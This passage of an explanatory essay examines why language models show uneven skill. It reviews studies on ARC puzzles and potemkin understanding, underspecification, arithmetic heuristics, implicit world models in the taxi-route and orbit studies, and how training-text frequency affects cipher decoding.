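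| Sizes from top to bottom | Intended rule removes | Gemini's rule removes | o3's rule removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 9 and 4 cells | top and bottom | top and bottom | top and bottom |
| 4, 9 and 5 cells | top and bottom | top and bottom | top only |
| 9, 4 and 5 cells | top and bottom | middle and bottom | middle only |

All three rules would get full marks on a test that contained only grids like the first. If the objects were all the same size, Gemini's rule would remove the two with the lowest colour numbers, so recolouring an object could change the answer. The colour numbers are arbitrary labels that a person looking at the picture never sees.

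### Right answers from other rules

Beger and colleagues sorted the stated rules into three classes: intended rules, unintended rules that still fit every demonstration, and wrong rules. In the setting they analysed, the models could also run Python code, and o3 scored 75.6%. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. The share was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

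Some unintended rules were clever. In a task about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of cells divided by the area of the rectangle around them. This often works because a partly covered shape shows fewer cells, but it can fail because a hollow square on top would also have a low density.

A few demonstrations rarely determine a single rule, and Beger and colleagues do not call the unintended rules mistakes. However, based on the published percentages, o3 got the grid right about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule and about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one that fit the demonstrations. The comparison is partly circular because the answer key follows the intended rule, but it still matters to anyone who wants a model to continue a pattern as a person would.

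The human figure of 7% may be too low. The researchers could not classify the rules behind another 19% of people's correct grids, because the rules were unclear or missing. If all of those grids came from bad rules, the human share would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also saw the puzzles as pictures, without the colour numbers, and nobody has tested whether they would use the numbers if they saw them.

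The digits seem to help models more than arbitrary labels should. In a preliminary test, the researchers replaced the ten digits in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "?" and gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2. Its average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

A model's stated rule might also differ from whatever produced its answer. In over 90% of the cases the researchers checked, the output grid matched the stated rule, so the rules describe the models' behaviour at least fairly well. But the models often changed the kind of rule they stated for the same item. When each model attempted 48 of the items three times, its rule fell into the same class all three times on only about 55% of them.

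People find wrong rules too. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied thousands of wrong answers to ARC puzzles. They had a language model edit a few lines of a program for the correct rule, and kept the edited program if it reproduced a particular wrong answer. This worked for about half of the human errors they analysed. The resulting programs were usually simpler than the correct one. About a fifth of the errors explained this way came from rules that fit some of the demonstrations but not all. One such rule picked the rightmost object instead of the rarest, which was right for two demonstrations and wrong for the third. Reasoning models made the same kinds of errors.

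Only 1.7% of the human errors that the method could explain came from a rule that fit every demonstration. In the ConceptARC study, 52% of o3's wrong grids came from such a rule. This suggests that people more often overlook evidence, while o3 accounts for it in a way people would not. The two figures are only loosely comparable because the puzzles differ and LeGris and colleagues searched only for rules close to the correct one.

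### The same puzzles as pictures

Scores fell sharply when Beger and colleagues gave the models pictures instead of numbers. The table shows results when the models could use Python. The figures for intended rules when the models were given numbers are calculated from the study's percentages.

| Model | Numbers: right grid | Numbers: intended rule | Pictures: right grid | Pictures: intended rule |
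|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 58% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When the puzzles were presented as numbers, o3 and Gemini produced the right grid more often than they found the intended rule, so their scores overstated their grasp of the concepts. Scores on puzzles presented as pictures understated all three models' grasp, because the models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid.

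Much of the models' difficulty with pictures came from misreading them. They often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place, and such errors affected 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. o3 got only 5.6% of the grids right without Python, but 29.2% when it could use Python to analyse the image with standard software. The lower score had therefore understated its competence. But the models also found fewer intended rules with pictures than with numbers, so poor drawing of the final grid cannot explain the whole drop in score.

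### Potemkin understanding

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) give a general explanation of why a test that works for people can mislead when a model takes it. An exam can test people's understanding with only a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question is enough to expose the mistake.

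Let f* be the correct way of sorting examples into those that fit a concept and those that do not, and let F be the set of ways in which people sort them. A keystone is a smallest set of questions that someone whose way of sorting is in F can answer without error only by using f*. A model may sort examples in a way outside F, so it can answer every keystone question correctly and still depart from f* elsewhere. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages said to have been built to impress Catherine the Great.

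Researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, using a correct definition as the initial test of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples, generate new ones under given constraints, and edit examples to make them fit the concept or stop fitting it. After a correct definition, they misclassified about 28% of examples, where guessing would misclassify half, and failed about 40% of the generation and editing questions. For instance, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't.

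A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't test people on the same questions, so their claim that people who can define a concept can also use it is an assumption. The post still counts the results as some evidence of poor generalisation, and its author doubts that people would fail as often.

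In a second test, a model produced an example or a counterexample of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judged whether it fit the concept. GPT-4o's judgement contradicted its output about 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. But consistency did not guarantee correct use. On the main test, DeepSeek-R1 made about as many generation errors as DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length, and more editing errors.

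### Five uses of one rule

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied this idea to ARC. A concept such as the haiku is all over the training text, whereas a solver has to work out an ARC rule from a few demonstrations. They tested five uses of each rule, every time in a new conversation with the same demonstrations:

- **Definition.** The model writes a program that carries out the rule, and the program has to work on hundreds of further grids.
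- **Classification.** The model judges whether each of five new pairs of grids follows the rule, and has to get all five right.
- **Generation.** The model invents a new pair that follows the rule.
- **Editing.** The model repairs a pair that breaks the rule, without changing too much of it.
- **Inversion.** The model receives a final grid and finds a starting grid that would lead to it. For a rule that slides a coloured cell to the right-hand end, it might receive 0 0 0 6 and answer 0 6 0 0.

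On the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, five models from early 2026 scored 63% to 89% on the standard test, which asks for one output grid. They used the rule correctly in all five ways tested on only 21% to 58% of the tasks.

| Model | Standard test | All five uses | Expected if successes were unrelated | Lowest single use | All five uses, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 40.0% | 75.9% | 4% |
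| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 30.2% | 66.8% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 34.0% | 73.6% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 8.1% | 42.4% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 20.1% | 63.5% | 2% |

The standard test poorly predicted even how the models would rank on passing all five uses. Kimi K2.5 came last on the standard test, but passed all five uses nearly twice as often as MiniMax M2.5 and about as often as Claude Opus 4.6.

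Part of the fall comes from requiring five successes instead of one. A solver that succeeds at each use 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, passes all five on 0.9⁵ = 59% of tasks. Beger and colleagues therefore multiplied each model's five success rates to find the joint score it would get if its successes were unrelated. For GPT-5.4, this gives 0.736 × 0.838 × 0.772 × 0.840 × 0.851 = 34.0%. If the model's failures instead overlapped as much as possible, its joint score would equal its lowest single score, 73.6%. Its actual joint score, 46.6%, is about a third of the way from 34.0% to 73.6%.

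Success at one use of a rule therefore predicts success at another, but only weakly, and part of this link arises because some tasks are harder than others in every form. The stronger models' scores did not drop sharply on any one use. GPT-5.4, for example, scored between 73.6% and 85.1% on each, compared with 84.2% on the standard test.

The researchers also checked whether testing different uses exposes failures that repeating one use would miss, using 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything. When they tested each of the five uses once, they found at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% when they tested a single use five times. The difference is statistically significant but small, and it almost disappears without the generation questions (15.0% against 14.4%). Most of these failures therefore look like general unreliability, which repeating one kind of test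 would also have revealed.

When the researchers varied the grids in the same 20 tasks, GPT-5.4 failed at least one of ten rounds on 15 of the tasks. But the programs it had written kept working, even on thousands of extra grids. On those tasks, it had evidently found a general rule and could write it down, but often made mistakes when it had to apply the rule itself.

### Models that contradict their own programs

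Beger and colleagues compared each model's program with its answers to other questions, using only programs that worked on the demonstrations and the original test grid. On the public tasks, the programs matched 99.1% of the models' correct answers but only 21.1% of their wrong ones. The researchers conclude that models often give answers that contradict rules they have correctly formalised.

The 21.1% is a poor measure of how often these contradictions occur, since a correct program must disagree with a wrong answer. The more relevant figure is how often a model with a working program answered wrongly. By the study's counts, this happened on the public tasks in 7% of classification judgments, 16% of generation attempts and 10% of inversions. The model also gave these answers in separate conversations, where it couldn't see its program. People who know how to do long division make slips too,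 although there are no human figures for comparison here.

The contradictions were more common in P-ARC, a set of 50 new tasks the researchers made by hand. Models with a working program misjudged 19% of pairs, and failed 40% of generation attempts and 30% of inversions. Their programs were also less general, since only about half of those that worked on the demonstrations and the test grid also worked on the further grids, compared with over 90% on the public tasks. A program that fails on the further grids fits everything the model has seen but isn't the intended rule, like Gemini's sorting rule in the ConceptARC study.

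On the new tasks, the models also accepted as correct between 47% and 71% of the wrong grids that people had made, but a far smaller share of most kinds of machine-made error. Some of the human-made grids may follow another rule that also fits the demonstrations.

The overall scores of 1% to 8% on the new tasks should be interpreted carefully. The tasks were harder to begin with, and scores on the standard test fell to between 17% and 64%. A score of 8% is eight successes across two runs of 50 tasks. There was also no formal human study. Usually two or three team members tried each task, and the team kept it if at least one person other than its author solved it. Nobody has reported how often people pass all five uses. If they passed each one 73% of the time, as they did with the grids in ConceptARC, and their mistakes were unrelated, they would pass all five on only 21% of tasks.

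The contrast with the public tasks is still informative, because developers have trained on those tasks and familiarity may have raised the public scores. OpenAI trained o3 on ARC-AGI-1 training data, and Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4.6.

More reasoning might raise the scores on both sets. The researchers mostly used low reasoning effort to save money, and when they switched off Claude's reasoning, its joint score on the public tasks fell from 37.6% to 21.8%. They also didn't test any models from autumn 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra. The study shows that in early 2026 a model could score high on ARC-AGI-1 without using the rule reliably, but not whether this is still true of the best models.

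### Ten grids for every rule

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) avoided the complication of five different uses by giving models more grids of the standard kind. They built a program that generated 1,600 new tasks for the 16 ConceptARC concepts, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids. Reviewers checked that every rule was consistent and that the demonstrations were enough to determine it.

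The best open model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid on 93.2% of the tasks but all ten on only 23.2%, so on 70% of the tasks it solved some grids and failed others that follow the same rule. If its results on the grids had been independent, with the same chance of success on each, it would have solved all ten on about 1% of tasks (0.635¹⁰). If it had either fully grasped or fully missed each rule, it would have solved all ten on 63.5%.

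The tasks are unlikely to be the main problem, since for 68.9% of them at least one of the models solved all ten grids. Occasional slips matter more, because a solver that knows the rule and applies it correctly to each grid 95% of the time gets ten in a row right only 60% of the time. But slips at that rate would usually leave nine or ten grids correct, whereas the share of tasks Qwen3.5-27B solved fell steadily as the required number of correct grids rose from one to ten.

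The same model scored 86.7% on the original ConceptARC, which has been public since 2023. The researchers judged their new tasks to be no harder and suspect that the old ones had leaked into training data. Some of the difference comes from a change in format. The new counting tasks present their answers in a less familiar way, and the model's score on counting fell from 91% to 33%.

Results from a much smaller network show how much the number of examples matters. The network had 18 million weights and no earlier training. When trained on three demonstrations per task, it solved all ten grids on only 2% of the tasks. With 24 demonstrations per task, it solved all ten on 58.3%, far more than any of the large models did with three. A network can thus learn many of these rules fairly robustly from about two dozen examples, but Chollet's definition of intelligence requires learning them from only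 a few.

Mondorf and colleagues also recorded the internal activity of Qwen3.5-27B just after it had processed the three demonstrations of a task. They measured how often two tasks with the same operation, such as recolouring, moving or removing objects, had more similar activity than two tasks with different operations. Chance would give 50%. The figure reached 73.4% in the later layers, and was still 71.6% when they compared only tasks whose grids looked alike. Grouping tasks by ConceptARC's own concepts gave 64.5%, and grouping them by which objects the rule selects gave 57.7%.

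Tasks with different scenes and different rules produced similar internal activity when they shared an operation, which is hard to explain if the models only match surface patterns. However, the researchers have not shown that the models use this activity to produce their answers. The natural next experiment would be to alter the activity and see whether the answers change.

It may also help to explain the partial successes. In the task about top and bottom objects, every model identified removal as the operation, but Gemini and o3 misidentified which objects to remove. A model that represents the operation well and the selection poorly would make such errors. But Qwen3.5-27B's scores do not clearly fit this explanation, because they were slightly higher on concepts that mainly concern selection (66.0%) than on those that mainly concern the operation (60.9%).

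Solving one grid of a task is a poor predictor of solving the others, which weakens the case that high scores show general ability. When Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of a task's ten grids, it solved all ten only about 25% of the time. The best reply from those who defend high scores is that the newest models may be reliable enough to close this gap, which they could test by giving those models ten grids per rule at full reasoning effort. The critics' case is also weakened, because models often find the intended rule, sometimes even when their answers are wrong. A single grid, solved or failed, is therefore weak evidence of whether a model has found the rule.

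## Do networks learn many local rules instead of the general one?

A model that solves some grids of a puzzle but fails on others may have learned rules that each cover only some cases. A small experiment from September 2026 shows how a network can score almost perfectly on its own test without learning the general rule.

### A network that fails the easiest puzzle

The 15-puzzle is a four-by-four tray with tiles numbered 1 to 15 and one empty square. The player slides tiles into the empty square until the numbers are in order. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small transformer from scratch on a million solutions to random boards, all produced by the same algorithm. Each solution is a line of symbols: 16 for the starting board, one for each tile moved, and a full stop. The network learned to predict the next symbol, as a language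 model does.

The network reproduced the algorithm's exact moves on 2,996 of 3,000 new random boards. It solved two others in a different way and failed on the remaining two. It can't have done this from memory, because the puzzle has over ten trillion solvable arrangements and the training set contained about one in ten million of them.

Bhatia then gave the network a board one move from solved. It made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already in order, where it only had to output the full stop. It assigned probabilities above 97% to its initial wrong moves.

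Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training set probably contained none. Failing on all of these boards would raise the network's expected error, R_P, by about 0.00003 percentage points, which is too little to noticeably affect training or show up in a test on random boards.

Yet the network had encountered boards one move from solved a million times, because every solution passes through one. It could make the final move after a long series of moves, but not when the same position was the starting board. Its choice of move evidently depended on the earlier moves as well as the current board, although a person who knows the puzzle needs to look only at the current board.

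### Why training doesn't pick out the general rule

A network with two weights can fit its training data without learning the general rule. Suppose it predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the true rule is y = 2x₁. If x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training example, any weights that add up to 2 fit the data perfectly.

The usual training method, gradient descent, repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Because the two inputs are equal in every training example, it changes both weights by the same amount. Weights that start at 0 and 0 end at 1 and 1, and weights that start at 1 and 0 end at 1.5 and 0.5. On a new example with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the right answer is 2, but these networks give 1 and 1.5.

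Both networks have zero error on the training distribution. The result depended on the starting weights and on how gradient descent spreads its changes, not on the rule the designer had in mind. These are sources of inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. Let F* be the set of functions that a training procedure could return and whose R_P is close to the lowest possible. The procedure is underspecified if F* has many members, and this matters when they behave differently on other distributions. A held-out test can't distinguish them because they all do about equally well on it.

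The skin-lesion networks that relied on rulers had a different problem, because using the ruler lowered their error on the training distribution. With underspecification, the right rule would score as well as the wrong one, but training does not favour it.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the problem with a standard model of an epidemic. It has two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. In the early stages, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. If β = 0.3 and D = 10, the rate is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 per day. If β = 0.7 and D = 2, it is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so both pairs fit the early case numbers equally well. But the model's equations give the largest share of people infected at once as

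1 − (1 + ln(βD)) / (βD),

which is 30% when β is 0.3 and about 5% when β is 0.7.

They found the same effect in image networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, among other things. The copies averaged 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's standard score poorly predicted its score on the pixelated pictures. When the brightness was changed instead, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so chance determined only some of the copies' behaviour.

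### Arithmetic from many small rules

Underspecification explains why a network may not learn the general rule, but not what it learns instead. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked inside four language models to find out how they solve arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68.

To find the parts responsible, the researchers gave a model a sum, such as 226 − 68, and replaced one component's activity with activity recorded on a different sum, such as 21 + 17. The component mattered if this made the right answer less likely or the other sum's answer more likely. In Llama3-8B, the model they studied most closely, the parts they identified accounted for 96% of its performance on sums it got right. About 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, were enough in the middle and later layers.

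Most of these units followed a simple rule. For example, one became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and made the numbers in that range more likely as answers. Others responded to features such as an even first number. The researchers matched 91% of the important units to such rules, which they call heuristics.

Several such rules can together determine an answer that no single one does. Suppose one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results from 140 to 165. The first rule leaves 31 candidates, the second narrows them to 158, 168 and 178, and the third leaves only 158.

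When the researchers switched off all the units for one heuristic, accuracy on the sums it applied to fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Other heuristics still supported the right answer. Switching off units from several heuristics that applied to a particular sum reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of units from unrelated heuristics, so the heuristics do help produce the answers.

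Sums that Llama3-8B got wrong had slightly more relevant units than sums it got right, but those units gave the correct answer less total support. So the models' wrong answers didn't come from too few heuristics.

A set of heuristics could in principle give exact answers, since knowing a result's approximate size and its last digit can be enough to identify it. The finding also comes from models that had to answer immediately, without written working, and that read each number as one symbol instead of a row of digits. This makes the school method of adding column by column hard to use. A model that writes out its working could follow that method even if it uses heuristics for each step.

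### An impossible map of Manhattan

A network's behaviour across many related situations can also reveal whether it has a coherent model of its subject. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes between the pick-up and drop-off points of New York taxi rides. Each route consisted of the origin, the destination and a list of compass directions. The training data included no map, but a network that predicted every possible route correctly would in effect have learned the street plan.

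The researchers trained three networks, each on a different kind of route: the shortest routes, the shortest routes after random changes to street lengths that imitated traffic, and random wandering. All three networks chose a legal next turn almost every time. The one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places.

Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same onward journeys. The table shows how well the networks met this condition, and how often they gave a valid route when the researchers randomly replaced some of their turns with other legal ones.

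| Training routes | Number of routes | Same onward journeys | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 2.9 million | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest with simulated traffic | 31 million | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random wandering | 91 million | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The network trained on shortest routes succeeded 69% of the time, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make it fail. Its training routes averaged about 40 symbols. If each of 40 turns has a 1% chance of being replaced, a route has no detours 0.99⁴⁰ = 67% of the time, close to the network's success rate.

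Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the routes of the network trained on random wandering. They kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route required one. The map contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. To check whether occasional slips could explain this, they added errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one.

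But this network was also the one that handled detours. It gave a valid route 97% of the time even with half its turns replaced, so an incoherent map doesn't necessarily make a network fragile. With 75% replaced, its success rate fell to 74%.

### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts how planets move has learned the law behind their motion. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

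By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the network further to predict this force, giving it 1% of the true values for orbits in our solar system. Its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for formulas that fitted its predictions. In five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, including one in which the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

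The researchers conclude that the network behaves as if it uses a different law for each sample. The five formulas are weak evidence that it contains five laws, because inaccurate predictions alone can make a formula search give a different result each time. The poor force predictions are stronger evidence that it hadn't learned Newton's law in a form it could readily use for a new task.

Predicting orbits doesn't require knowing about forces. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and fitting an ellipse to past positions is enough to continue an orbit.

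### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suggest that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network has several disconnected versions of what should be one piece of knowledge, such as how to count. It is entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect one another. For example, changing the hair colour in a generated picture might also change the leaves in the background.

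Their main evidence comes from two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network receives the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, so the picture shows its behaviour on every possible input. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose images they liked and a program bred new variants of the networks behind them. The researchers trained the other with gradient descent to copy the finished skull.

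In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and changing a single weight can make the skull open its mouth or wink. In the copy, symmetry appears only in the final layer, and changing a weight distorts the picture in meaningless ways. Visitors to Picbreeder had selected symmetrical images long before any of them looked like a skull, so later networks could build on that symmetry.

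The comparison shows that two networks can behave identically even though they work very differently inside. It is weaker evidence about how large models generalise, because the copy was trained on every pixel of a single picture. It saw no other skulls from which to learn that skulls are usually symmetrical, and there were no unseen pixels to test it on.

Kumar and colleagues also give examples from larger models. In all three attempts at each question, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but answered 10 for the same sum with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. Such failures would make sense if a model learns arithmetic separately in many contexts. Because calculus and simple sums appear together during training, the model may develop special tricks for the arithmetic in calculus before it has a general method to reuse.

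GPT-4 no longer made the mistake with animals. Its correct answers could mean either that it had learned one method for counting everything or that it had practised enough with animals for a separate method for counting them to work.

### When networks do find a general rule

The best-known examples of networks switching to a general rule come from modular addition, where numbers wrap round, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Researchers train a small network on some of the possible pairs and test it on the rest. At first, it gets the training pairs right and most of the others wrong, as a memorised table would. Much later in training, its score on the held-out pairs rises to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

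In 2023, Neel Nanda and others examined such a network and found that it treated numbers as angles and combined them using trigonometry. Turning 9/12 of a circle and then another 5/12 ends at 2/12, and the same method works for every pair. One proposed reason for the switch is that training also penalised large weights, and a compact method can produce the same answers with smaller weights than a table.

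The network does change from memorising to using a general algorithm, but it still handles only the clock size it trained on. Nikankin and colleagues note that it is unclear whether results from small, specialised networks extend to large language models. They examined versions of one such model, Pythia-6.9B, saved at different stages of training, and found that its arithmetic heuristics had developed gradually, with no sign that a different method had ever been the main one.

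Results from the board game Othello are more mixed. Kenneth Li and others trained networks on lists of moves and could then read the positions of the pieces from a network's internal activity. In the 2024 taxi study, Vafa and colleagues tested two of these networks for coherence. The one trained on artificially generated games usually treated different openings as equivalent when they led to the same board, and it played almost perfectly after forced detours. The one trained on championship games did badly on both tests.

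However, other researchers found that a network trained on artificial games tracked the board with many local rules. According to Kumar and colleagues, one rule applied only if someone had just played on square A4 and there were already pieces on B4 and C4. Many local rules can therefore produce coherent behaviour if they cover enough cases.

A network may also learn only as much of the board as its task requires. In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues retrained Othello networks to output the whole board. When a network got the board wrong, its version often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true one. The original training had only required predicting legal moves, so it did little to teach the networks to distinguish such boards.

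In both the Othello and taxi studies, the more coherent networks had trained on artificial or random sequences, which include situations that skilled players and sensible drivers avoid. The amount of data alone doesn't explain the difference between the taxi networks. The network trained with simulated traffic had many more weights and over ten times as many training routes as the one trained on shortest routes, but it handled detours worse.

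In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure in the orbit study to the network's design, specifically to how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so the network started with no information about which intervals were neighbours. After training, a linear formula applied to the symbols' internal representations recovered only 86% of the variation in true position. Without an accurate representation of position, the network couldn't reliably calculate distances, let alone a force that depends on distance.

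Liu and colleagues gave their network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the past positions during training, so that it learned to tolerate its own small errors. When it could see a long stretch of the orbit, it learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When it could see only the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of force. The reason is that, over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

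next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse, so the network has to work out the acceleration, which depends on the force.

The same type of network can learn a curve-fitting rule or a law of motion, depending on the input it is given. But Liu and colleagues chose these conditions knowing which law they wanted it to learn, and their simulated orbits were simpler than those in the 2025 study. A developer training a model on the whole internet can't choose conditions this way for every subject.

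### What the explanation predicts for larger models

If larger models mostly add more local rules, their average scores should rise while their behaviour in rare cases still depends on chance. D'Amour and colleagues found some evidence of this in 30 copies of a larger image network that had first trained on 300 million pictures. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied settings and positions, the copies averaged 52.0%, compared with 25.9% for the smaller ResNet-50, but the standard deviation between copies was also larger, at 0.5 points instead of 0.2. On pixelated pictures, however, the larger network's copies were more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points instead of 2.4.

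Random tests should also become worse at finding the remaining failures. A test of 10,000 random 15-puzzle boards has only about a 0.3% chance of including a board within 20 moves of the solution, so it would probably miss a network's failures on such boards. Someone who uses the network for these easy boards would notice the failures immediately.

Retraining a network on a few questions it failed can help show whether it learns a general rule or only more local ones. If it learns only local rules, it should solve close variants of those questions but still fail more distant ones. This is roughly what happened when the developer of the Go program KataGo trained it on particular rings of stones and attackers found new rings that beat it. If a network learns a general rule, whole families of failures should disappear, including cases it wasn't trained on.

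Kumar and colleagues expect fractured knowledge to cause the most trouble at the frontiers of a subject, where little training text exists. Yet by late 2026, language models had proved famous open conjectures. This is evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis, at least in mathematics. It is compatible with a weaker version, in which a model answers quick questions using many local rules but can find and apply general ones when it works through a problem at length.

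## Do the failures follow the gaps in the training text?

A network that learns many local rules should have its best ones where it saw the most examples. A second explanation of uneven skill is therefore that a language model does well on cases that were common in its training text and badly on rare ones, even when the rare ones are no harder. This idea is related to Gary Marcus's older argument that networks fail outside the space their training examples cover. If it is right, someone who knew what the text contained could predict many of the failures.

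### Common ciphers and rare ones

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 2, "cat" becomes "ecv". To decode a message, you move every letter back by the same number of places, and this procedure works for all 25 shifts. But people write about some shifts more often than others. Forum users hide spoilers with a shift of 13, Julius Caesar used 3, and 1 is a natural choice for a first example.

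In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, messages in all 25 ciphers, each time with the shift and an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It decoded at least half the messages for each of the three common shifts and less than 3% for each of the others. Some of its wrong answers were fluent English. With a shift of 12, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

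Frequency doesn't explain the whole pattern. In C4, a public collection of web text, 13 is by far the most common shift, yet GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the mix of documents in GPT-4's training text may have differed from the mix in C4.

They found similar gaps in other tasks. GPT-4 could form a word from the first letters of a list of words 76% of the time, but from the second letters only 3% of the time. It correctly calculated (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, for 33% of the numbers they tried, and (7/5)x + 31 for none. Sorting provides the best check on whether the rare task is simply harder:

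| Sorting task | Mentions of this order in C4 | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Words, alphabetical | 95,942 | 80% |
| Words, reverse alphabetical | 629 | 32% |
| Numbers, ascending | 21,562 | 82% |
| Numbers, descending | 31,378 | 80% |

GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending and descending order, so sorting in reverse was not itself the difficulty. It did badly only with the order that people rarely mention.

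### Why likely answers are easier

Accuracy depends on how common the answer is as well as how common the task is. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences from a news site, but only 13% when the researchers replaced some of the words with unlikely ones and then shuffled the words. When it had to put a reversed list of words back in order, it scored 97% if the answer was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't.

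McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. For a given input, the probability of an output is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor measures how well the output fits the coded message, and the second measures how common the output is in general. Suppose a coded word could stand for either a rare word or a common one. The rare word fits better, by 0.6 to 0.4, but the common word is ten times as frequent. The products are in the ratio 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 10, so the common word gets 87% of the probability and the model will probably output it. The model need not carry out this calculation, but any system that predicts text well will tend to behave as if it did.

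If the model could decode perfectly, the first factor would be 0 for every wrong answer and frequency would make no difference. The effect of frequency should therefore shrink as models improve, and reappear on problems hard enough that the first factor is above 0 for some wrong answers.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1-preview did about equally well on the common and rare versions of the original tasks, including 100% and 99.9% on the two kinds of acronym. When they made the sorting task harder by using only words that began with "i", o1-preview did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It decoded ciphers with shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the message was a likely sentence, but did worse with 12 when the message was less likely. Its accuracy on the cipher messages ranged from 47% for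 the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

o1-preview also wrote far more working for the rare cipher and the rare acronym, even though its accuracy was nearly the same as on the common ones. Accuracy alone would have hidden this difference. Reasoning can make up for thin training text, but at a cost in computation.

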